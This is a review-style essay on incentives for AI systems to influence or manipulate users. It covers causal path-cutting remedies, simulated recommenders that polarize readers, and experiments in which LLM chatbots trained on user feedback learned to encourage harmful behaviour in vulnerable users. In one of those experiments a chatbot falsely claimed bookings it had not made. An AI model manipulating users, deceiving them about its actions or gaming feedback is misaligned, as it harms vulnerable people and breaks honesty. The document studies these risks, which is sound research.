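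A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in turn. A reader who doesn't click a suggestion leaves. Readers click a post about cats 50% of the time. They click a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. A path-specific recommender that holds opinions at their original value gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click. Its estimate for five panda posts is then about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

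Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get through only if that person is in the river. The agent can push the person in, which earns nothing in itself. A standard agent does so, takes the short way and collects 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed at its present value. It scores the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long way.

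Suppose the designers could quantify the harm and set a penalty of 11 for barging. The standard agent's behaviour would then be worth −1 and the path-specific agent's would still be worth 1, so the path-specific agent does better by a standard its designers never gave it. In a case this simple, as Farquhar and colleagues say, the designers could have trained a standard agent with the penalty instead. But the penalty has to exceed 9, which is how much more reward barging brings than the long way. With a penalty of 5, barging would still be worth 5. To choose a large enough penalty, the designers would need some idea of how much reward the harm brings, but they don't have to choose one if they cut the path.

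Even after the cut, the agent still responds to accidents. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes barges by mistake, and then takes the short way because the person's present position is now the river. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its average after subtracting the penalty for barging falls to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues think this behaviour is often right, since an agent should respond to changes it did not seek. But it also means that agents that barge by mistake more often get more ordinary reward. A firm that trained several path-specific agents and kept the one with the highest ordinary reward would select for accidental barging, and that selection could restore the incentive that the cut had removed from training.

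### How much a cut has to know

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to forecast the delicate state's default course. The methods differ in how much a designer must know about cause and effect.

| Baseline | Default course of the delicate state | What the designer must know to forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Its course under a trusted policy | How people respond to that policy |
| State | Its usual course, given its present value | How people tend to change naturally |
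| Fixed | No change | What people are like now |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as rougher substitutes, although all three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts in their simulation. Several earlier proposals are versions of these baselines. For example, the frozen preference model is a fixed baseline, and decoupled approval, which gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, is a policy baseline. Context swapping is an imperfect policy baseline because it returns each learner to the same environment after a set number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it.

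The table helps to test premise 2, that an estimate good enough to limit an effect is good enough to exploit it. A manipulator has to know how actions change the delicate state and which of those changes raise the reward. With a fixed baseline, the designer needs to know only the reward for each action when the delicate state keeps its present value. On the panda site, that is the 40% chance that an ordinary reader clicks a panda post. The designer doesn't need to know that converted readers click every time, which is what makes panda posts rewarding to show. So a fixed baseline can remove an incentive using knowledge that would be of little help to an exploiter.

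A policy baseline, by contrast, requires a model of how recommendations change readers' interests, because the designer has to forecast how those interests would develop under a trusted recommender. A simulator that can run the trusted recommender can probably run others. Farquhar and colleagues point out that drawing the delicate state from the agent's own policy instead of the trusted one recovers the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Changing that one setting in the simulator would therefore restore the incentive to influence readers that the baseline was meant to remove. This strongly supports premise 2 where designers use policy baselines.

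Experiments cannot replace the simulator for effects that take more than one step. Suppose a good recommendation makes a reader visit more often. More visits bring more clicks, which the designer wants to reward, but they also shape the reader's interests, which the designer wants to leave out. The path-specific objective therefore depends on how much this reader would click if they visited often while their interests developed as if they had visited rarely. No experiment can put one reader in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a general theorem showing that experiments cannot identify such effects. A designer can still compute them by adding assumptions about how hypothetical versions of a person are related. The designer can build those assumptions into a simulator, but there may be no way to check them for real readers.

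Even a poor default removes the incentive, so forecast errors matter less here than they would for a penalty or for an exploiter, who needs roughly correct predictions. A designer might therefore be able to remove the incentive with a simulator too crude to support much manipulation.

### Influence without an incentive

A cut doesn't prevent side effects on the delicate state, so Farquhar and colleagues require that state to be stable. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, making someone type out a command before deleting their files protects against accidents but not against intruders.

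They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail. If the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalize them, a recommender that looks only for interesting content will radicalize them. One such case is enough to show that a state is unstable, whereas showing that it is stable is much harder because it means ruling out harm from every kind of ordinary behaviour. In their simulated recommender, even random recommendations caused some drift.

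Armstrong and Gorman point out that a system can go on behaving as if it were manipulating people after its designers have cut the causal path. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to maximize purchases. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is worth buying. Carey and colleagues' remedy would score each match by what the player would have bought if they had kept their original ranking of the weapons.

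This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with an expensive, flashy sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the match against the flashy sword distorts how the player ranks them. Once the system restores the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it has no incentive to choose the flashy opponent.

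The cut may fail if the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. Players who lose to a mace come to overrate maces, but they also start to learn how to use one, so a distorted ranking and some knowledge of maces always occur together in the system's data. The cut requires the system to predict what a player would buy who had learned about maces but kept their original ranking, and the data contain no such player. The system might attribute purchases to the ranking, in which case the cut works. It could equally attribute them to knowledge of the weapon, and then restoring the ranking changes nothing in its predictions and it goes on matching new players against the mace. Both models fit the data perfectly. More data might include a few players who learned about maces without changing their ranking, but they could be unusual people, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and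 the system would then treat everyone as if they were like the artist.

The researchers behind the diagrams replied in the comments that a missing control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, since the system could learn to act as if it were targeting the ranking. The theorem still holds, because it concerns agents that are optimal for the modified diagram. But a real system optimizes a model learned from data, and the influence that designers remove from one variable can return through another that is correlated with it. To tell the two models of the mace apart, designers would need to see knowledge and ranking vary separately, perhaps through an experiment that teaches some players to use a mace without the defeat. The cut becomes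 more reliable as designers better understand how the game persuades people to spend, which restores some of the support that premise 1 lost because of the fixed baseline.

### When people's standards change too

These remedies assume that someone can say what a good outcome is once the influence is removed. That becomes difficult when the influence changes the standards people judge by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. In the dynamic version, actions can also change the person's state of mind $c$, and each state of mind has its own reward function $R_c$.

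In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist and rates the first exposure at −100. Once he has become one, he rates each further exposure at 100. Under what they call real-time reward, Bob scores each step by the standards he holds at that moment, and leaving him alone scores zero. Exposure totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three, so a system that maximizes this reward will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

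Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version for settings with two reward functions, predictable transitions and no way to return to the original reward function. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, by any fixed margin, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the person. Intuitively, the loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step. A change that loses 100 units of reward and then gains 1 per step yields a net gain after about 100 steps.

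Shortening an agent's horizon can remove some incentives to influence people but leave others. *MONA* (2025) applies the path test to a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained with this method has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. Those rewards include the approval, so the agent would still have an incentive to sway the overseer if an action could do so directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which earns its reward within a single step. A recommender with a longer horizon might avoid clickbait because it would account for the later loss of trust. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

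They then compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that seems bad in some example or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. For example, scoring everything by Bob's initial standards can lock him into them. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it converts him back.

The objective closest to a path-specific one scores each step by the standards the person would have had without the system:

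$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \sum_c P(c_t = c \mid \text{no AI})\, R_c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Carroll, Foote and colleagues test this objective on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never tries on his own. If the system pushes him into it, he finds that he hates the life. The objective scores that life by the standards he would have had without the system. By those standards he would still want to be a poet, so the system keeps him writing, though by his new standards every step is worth −10. The objective doesn't reward the system for changing Derek's standards, but they change as a side effect of what it does reward, so they were not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

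Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly than causal diagrams do, so that it includes side effects. On their definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with a system that does nothing, whether or not the change helps to earn reward. A designer can't tell from a diagram whether an objective meets this definition. The designer has to predict how people would change under the optimal policies and under inaction, and that prediction is a self-influence estimate.

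One of the eight objectives allows only policies under which the person's standards develop as they would have without the system. To enforce that, a designer would need an accurate estimate of how every policy under consideration affects those standards, and in most of the examples only doing nothing qualifies. Another objective accepts influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer the result to inaction. This leaves room for a good tutor or therapist, but it requires the designer to know all of those possible versions, and it also often permits only inaction.

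Even a perfect estimate would not show which influence is acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a second case, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired but is glad of it when she is energized. This case has the same mathematical structure and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A designer who penalizes or cuts influence has to base that judgement on something outside the model.

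Carroll, Foote and colleagues also address dual use, arguing that modelling influence helps cautious people more than malicious ones. Anyone who wants to influence people can already reward a system for doing so, they argue, whereas avoiding unwanted influence is much harder without a model of it. This is persuasive for their formalism, which contains no facts about how any real person changes, but less so for a simulator fitted to real users, which would give those facts to whoever ran it.

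## Simulated learners with no explicit model of their influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that anyone who wants a system to influence people can simply reward it for doing so. If they are right, a learner should be able to find ways to influence its data by trial and error. Simulations are a good way to test this because the experimenters write the rules for how the data respond, and so know when influence would benefit the learner.

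### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two environments, which they call unit tests. The environments are simple enough that if a learner doesn't act on an incentive, the reason is probably not a lack of ability. In both, the learner can improve its later scores by changing its own data, but only by accepting a worse score now. It fails the test if it does this.

The first test is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, with no information to go on:

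$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1).$$

Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for each. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the state $s$ is 0 at the next step and $y_1$ is exactly zero. Otherwise $s$ is 1 and $y_1$ varies. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on $y_2$ and lowers the next step's error on $y_1$ by $\sigma^2$, so it reduces the total expected loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for $y_2$ and zero for $y_1$ has a loss of about 1.25.

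In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made the step before.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is still the wrong answer here, because the designers set the agent to maximize only its current reward. An agent that mostly cooperates has picked up on a payoff they meant to hide.

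Ordinary training passed both tests. In the prediction task, Krueger and colleagues used gradient descent on the current loss, which pulls the prediction for $y_2$ towards zero and has no term for the easier target that a bad prediction would produce. In the dilemma, they used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when reward follows it, and counted only the reward from the same step. Some theory also suggests that plain retraining is often well behaved. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves for a broad class of models that suitably regularized retraining settles on the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, up to a change of scale, even if the model's influence is much stronger.

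### How selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. After every interval of $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the copies with clones of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy's score was its result on the last step of the interval. The loss and the rewards stayed the same. Large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, in which some copy is more likely to do unusually well by luck.

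Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer horizon than the training inside each copy. Suppose one copy happens to cooperate for a whole ten-step interval and another defects throughout. On the last step the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to survive, although its own training pushes it to defect. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the cloning with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps. That also produced cooperation, but only when $T$ was greater than 1.

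Cloning produced cooperation even when $T$ was 1, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cloning also picks up a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago as well, so it is probably earning 0, while a copy that defects now probably defected a step ago and is earning −0.5. A defector earns more than a steady cooperator only on the first step after switching from cooperation. Selection on a single step's reward can therefore favour the habit of cooperating, even though cooperating always lowers the current step's reward by half a point.

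They tested this idea with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set the discount factor to zero, so later rewards didn't count, and used no cloning. The agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it chose its preferred action on about 95% of steps. If it had settled on defecting, its estimates would be about −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating, and it would keep defecting. If it had settled on cooperating, its estimates would be about −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting, which would lead it to switch. But only the first defection after cooperating earns 0.5, and each consecutive defection after that earns −0.5. The estimate for defecting soon falls back to the level of the estimate for cooperating, and the agent returns to cooperating.

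Agents did get stuck in this pattern. In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues display first, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, with both estimates staying near −0.07. Only 10 of the full 30 runs failed. Krueger and colleagues had set up an artificial start, giving the agent one false memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and setting the first step as though it had just cooperated. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. So the experiment is good evidence that a learner with no foresight, no outer loop and no model of its influence can act on a hidden incentive, but poor evidence about how often this would happen.

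### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was context swapping. In the dilemma, after an agent cooperates, it moves to another copy of the environment before the next step, and its replacement collects the extra point. Selection no longer favours cooperation, because cooperating now improves a rival's score.

In both tests this reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, and in the Q-learning experiment no agent cooperated most of the time. It was less reliable in small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and cloning at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

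Context swapping requires no knowledge of how the learner influences its data, but this may not refute premise 1, that limiting an effect requires estimating it. The copies of the unit tests are interchangeable, while copies of an audience may not be.

### A news recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten topics. At each step a reader arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses a topic for the top slot, and the reader clicks an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that type of reader then changes in proportion to its interest in the topic in the top slot, and its interest in that topic always grows.

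The experiment ran 20 recommenders at a time in each of 20 trials, with and without cloning every ten steps. Cloning, which favoured the most accurate recommenders, made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of reader.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift anyway, so comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Recommenders with cloning caused more drift than those without only when accuracy was above 60%, and they caused less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that cloning reveals. If so, a test on a weak recommender could be falsely reassuring. However, the result depends on the simulation's settings, and held as long as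 the starting audience was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. Krueger and colleagues point out that the audiences diverge over time, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. Farquhar and colleagues also attribute the failure to this divergence. They argue that, to remove the incentive, the substitute environment should match the one in which the learner made its decision, but each swapped audience has its own history.

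Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it increased drift, because training on varied audiences acted as regularization and made the recommenders more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried path-specific scoring with their fixed, policy and state baselines, using random recommendations as the trusted policy. They applied it only to the scores that decided which recommenders to clone. All three versions reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before, as intended.

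Much of the remaining drift can occur without an incentive, since even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows people the same topics more often.

### A recommender that polarizes readers before serving them

In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, the learner was meant to be short-sighted, but many real recommenders use reinforcement learning because it takes later clicks into account. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender to make 30 recommendations to each simulated user, with a discount factor of 0.999, so the last click counted about 97% as much as the first. At each step, the recommender chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It could observe only how often it had recommended each source to the user and how often the user had clicked.

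The training population had five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking anything else. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in an effect found in some research on social media, where people who see content from the opposing side become more attached to their own. Showing left-wing users a right-wing article therefore tended to raise their chance of clicking left-wing articles later, to a maximum of 75%.

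The recommender learned to exploit this effect. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they were by then more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it couldn't polarize, it recommended what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with more extreme users who had not appeared in training.

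A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raised the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a tenth. Seven of them would raise that chance from 40% to the maximum, but the recommender would lose about 2.1 clicks by showing them. Each later left-wing article would then get an average of 0.35 more clicks, so six of them would make up the loss. The recommender did not need to be given this calculation, because it could learn the value of each choice from many sessions with simulated users.

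Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, instead of the neural-network version that platforms use. Their experiment therefore shows what a learner would find with enough training in a very simple world, rather than how quickly a real platform would find it.

They also found that polarization brought little extra reward. A cruder recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best results earned a similar total. (It must have polarized some users by accident, since its random choices included articles from the opposing side.) Even so, training repeatedly converged on deliberate polarization. A small gain was apparently enough, because nothing in the objective penalized polarization.

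### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot has many more ways to influence people than a recommender with three sources. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

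In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if a chatbot can win good ratings from them by harmful means. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The prompt included a short description of each user's character, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target them when the descriptions left this out.

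Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

Filtering the training data with another model worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers filtered out conversations with harmful behaviour, the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

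The chatbot manipulated users in a somewhat different sense than the polarizing recommender did. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the chatbot could gain by influencing the user's rating but not by changing what the user would want later. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The users were also simulated, and the researchers argue only that some small minority of real users would plausibly give such ratings.

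It is also less clear that the chatbot lacked an estimate of its influence. No one supplied one, but language models are trained on a lot of text about how people respond to flattery. When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it sometimes gave the correct reasons for treating gameable users differently, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. So the experiment shows that designers don't have to provide an explicit estimate, but it can't rule out that the chatbot had an implicit one.

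*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later tested whether larger models behave better by training 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of three of these settings. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the other two settings, political questions and advice about risky behaviour, larger models exploited these users more, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.81.

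The settings differed in how a model could recognize a gameable user. The therapy prompts openly described the user's vulnerability and cast the model as a therapist, and larger models seem to have responded more cautiously to both. In the other settings, a model had to infer from a message's style that the user wanted approval, and larger models appear to have been better at noticing and exploiting this. A model's behavior before training did little to predict whether it would misbehave afterward.

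### What an explicit estimate would add

Manipulation therefore does not require an explicit self-influence estimate. Hiding the payoff is also fragile, because cloning revealed it without any change to the loss or the rewards. A firm might add such an outer loop for an unrelated reason, such as tuning a learning rate. The practical importance of this depends on how strong the selection is. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses these results and notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Choosing among four versions of a large model is much weaker selection than cloning among a thousand copies of a one-parameter policy. Short-sighted training can still be useful, and *MONA* uses it to replace multi-step reward hacking with a single-step kind that is easier to deal with.

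Even if learners can manage without an estimate of their influence, they would gain from having one, most obviously in speed. In the prediction task, cloning has nothing to select until some copy happens to predict more than 0.5, whereas a learner that knew the rule for $s$ could work out the trade before its first prediction.

Having to find a strategy by chance may sometimes protect people. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful replies rare, so later training seldom has one to reinforce. Their method compared five replies to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues instead picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so a single harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data. An accurate estimate of users' reactions might weaken this protection further, because the model could use it to find a reply it had never tried.

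Such an estimate can be easy to get. Hardt shows that if the response is linear and stable, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. As the video service kept retraining, its forecasts were 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each change was half the one before, and that ratio is the slope an exploiter would need. This method stops working once the forecasts have settled at 2, because there are no more changes to compare, and it can mislead if viewers' habits are also changing for other reasons.

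El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, give some evidence on how much a model of the audience helps in practice. They trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 people. In one version, the models learned only from the messages that the audience preferred. In another, they also learned to predict what each person would think of the messages. Trained models won more than half of their contests against the originals. Predicting the audience's thoughts raised their average win rate from 53.3% to 54.0% in elections and from 54.1% to 55.0% on social media, but made almost no difference in sales.

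The two versions had similar effects on harmful content on average, but the results varied widely. For example, one model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.0% with preferences alone and to 4.8% with predictions as well, while the other model's rate fell in both cases. The gains were modest, perhaps because nothing in the training made the models use their predictions when writing a message.

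A poor estimate can also be worse than none. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The developers found the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Training could therefore raise the predicted rating through flattery instead of better answers. The developers still used the predictions to rank candidate replies, which they say prevents over-optimization.

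An estimate of its influence might also help a learner plan ahead, but only if its reward depends on the future. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma that knew the whole reward table and maximized only its current reward would defect every time. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender planned 30 steps ahead without a model of its users' opinions, because it could repeat the same kind of session many times. An estimate would matter more where a learner gets few attempts, such as a single election, or where the benefit of influence takes years to arrive.

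The clearest evidence concerns targeting. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. When training hid the users' goals from the chatbot, it became more likely to side with everyone. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training made it side with people who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. When training stated the goals, the chatbot sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other people who were at fault.

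A stated goal is a fact about a user, not an estimate of how the chatbot will change them. But a user model that predicts people's reactions would provide similar information, and these results suggest that withholding such information may spread the harm instead of preventing it. When the goals were hidden, undeserved support rose almost as much for people at fault who had asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong (11 percentage points) as for those who had not asked (13 points).

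## Simulated recommenders trained on a learned model of users

The learners in the previous simulations mostly found ways to influence people by trial and error. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test more directly premise 2, that an estimate good enough to limit an effect is good enough to exploit it. They used one estimate for both purposes and compared the results. In the same user model, they trained one recommender to maximize engagement and another to do so without moving people far from where they would otherwise have been.

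### Learning how users change

The logs that the user model learns from contain lists of items and users' choices but no preferences, so the network guesses what the user likes at each step. A separate formula, the choice model, turns that guess into a probability of choosing each item, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Carroll and colleagues assume the choice model instead of learning it:

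$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}.$$

Here $u$ is the user's preferences, $x$ is an item, and $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the list. The product $x \cdot u$ is the user's engagement with the item, and $\beta$ measures how consistently users follow their tastes. If $\beta$ is zero, they pick from the list at random.

The designer can then use the model to simulate how users would change under a new recommender. But simulations that start from users' current preferences can miss harm, because an earlier recommender may already have pushed those preferences to extremes. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to predict how those initial preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

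The next step is to compare the forecast with the two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural preference shifts" that occur with random recommendations. Ideally, the natural shifts would be those of someone who could see and digest all the available content without a recommender selecting any of it, but no such person exists. The distance from either baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

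where $x_t$ is the item the user chose, $u_t$ is their preferences at the time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the baseline preferences. Suppose a recommender has turned a keen gardener into a fan of crime stories. If a crime story now gives her an engagement of 0.9 but would have given her original self only 0.1, it adds 0.8 to the distance. If her tastes changed but the items she chose suited her old and new tastes equally well, the distance would be zero.

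The last step is to subtract both distances from the reward. If $E$ is engagement and $I$ and $N$ are the values of the same items under initial and natural preferences, the penalized reward is

$$E - \nu_1(E - I) - \nu_2(E - N) = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)E + \nu_1 I + \nu_2 N.$$

Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally, which corresponds to setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. The penalized recommender therefore maximizes the sum $E + I + N$.

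### The simulated users

Checking the forecasts requires knowing users' true preferences, which no platform can observe, so Carroll and colleagues wrote rules for how simulated users behave. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match and negative when they are opposite. After each choice, users drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, and they expect future lists to resemble whatever dominated the last one. If a recommender keeps showing one kind of item, users' preferences therefore drift towards that kind.

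Two regions of the circle attract users because people there follow their tastes more consistently and so give more engagement. This consistency, $\beta$, peaks at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. Users started at around 130°. With random recommendations they mostly drifted towards the weaker attractor near 80°, while a recommender that maximized long-term engagement drove them to the stronger one near 270°.

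The user model learned from 7,500 logged sessions of ten steps each. In other sessions from the same logs, it predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It also forecast the natural drift of 1,000 users fairly accurately. This second test was fairly easy because in half the logged sessions the recommender had shown an even mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to what the random recommender does.

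### One user model, two objectives

Carroll and colleagues then trained the two recommenders by reinforcement learning. Both could choose among the same six kinds of list and received running estimates of the user's initial, current and natural preferences. Only the objective differed. The researchers also trained a second pair directly on the true rules, which is equivalent to giving them a perfect user model. The table shows how all four recommenders affected users under the true rules.

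| Trained in | Penalty | Engagement | Initial-preference score | Natural-shift score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned user model | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned user model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| True rules | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| True rules | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The negative scores in the first row mean that users were, on balance, choosing items they would have disliked at the start, and would also have disliked if their recommendations had been random. The penalty prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 14%.

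The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the sum, so its higher sum is expected. It is more informative that its advantage carried over from an imperfect user model to the true users. The first two rows also support premises 2 and 3. The same estimate served both purposes, and the recommender with no penalty exploited it. A firm could switch from one use to the other just by setting two weights in the reward to zero and retraining, which took less than half an hour on a laptop.

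Short-sighted training protected users less than the penalty did. Carroll and colleagues trained a short-sighted recommender on the true rules with no penalty, and it still moved users towards the stronger attractor, though less far. Its engagement was 5.71 and its sum was 9.69. This recommender didn't need to forecast how users would change, so a designer without a user model might still prefer it to the far-sighted recommender with no penalty.

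### Whether better knowledge helped both uses

Replacing the learned user model with the true rules raised the exploiter's engagement from 6.40 to 7.49 (about 17%) and the penalized recommender's sum from 15.52 to 16.05 (about 3%). So each recommender did better on its own objective with the true rules, as the video service did when its slope was corrected.

The exploiter gained more, but better knowledge also reduced the damage it did by both measures. Its initial-preference score rose from −1.24 to −0.08 and its natural-shift score from −1.83 to −1.09. A recommender with a faulty user model may shift people's preferences in ways that don't increase engagement. The reported standard errors, all below 0.1, describe variation between simulated sessions, not between training runs, so a difference this small might not reappear if someone retrained the recommenders.

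### Scoring a recommender in the model that trained it

A real designer would see only the learned model's scores. The next table gives them, with the true values in brackets.

| Trained in | Penalty | Engagement | Natural-shift score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned user model | No | 6.49 (6.40) | 1.48 (−1.83) | 7.17 (3.36) |
| Learned user model | Yes | 5.78 (5.48) | 4.41 (4.43) | 15.15 (15.52) |
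| True rules | No | 5.58 (7.49) | 2.05 (−1.09) | 8.91 (6.33) |
| True rules | Yes | 5.42 (5.28) | 3.88 (4.57) | 14.87 (16.05) |

The learned model overestimated the sum for the exploiter trained in it by more than a factor of two. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the model still ranked both penalized recommenders well above both exploiters. But an auditor who approved any recommender with an estimated sum above 5 would have approved the exploiter trained in the model.

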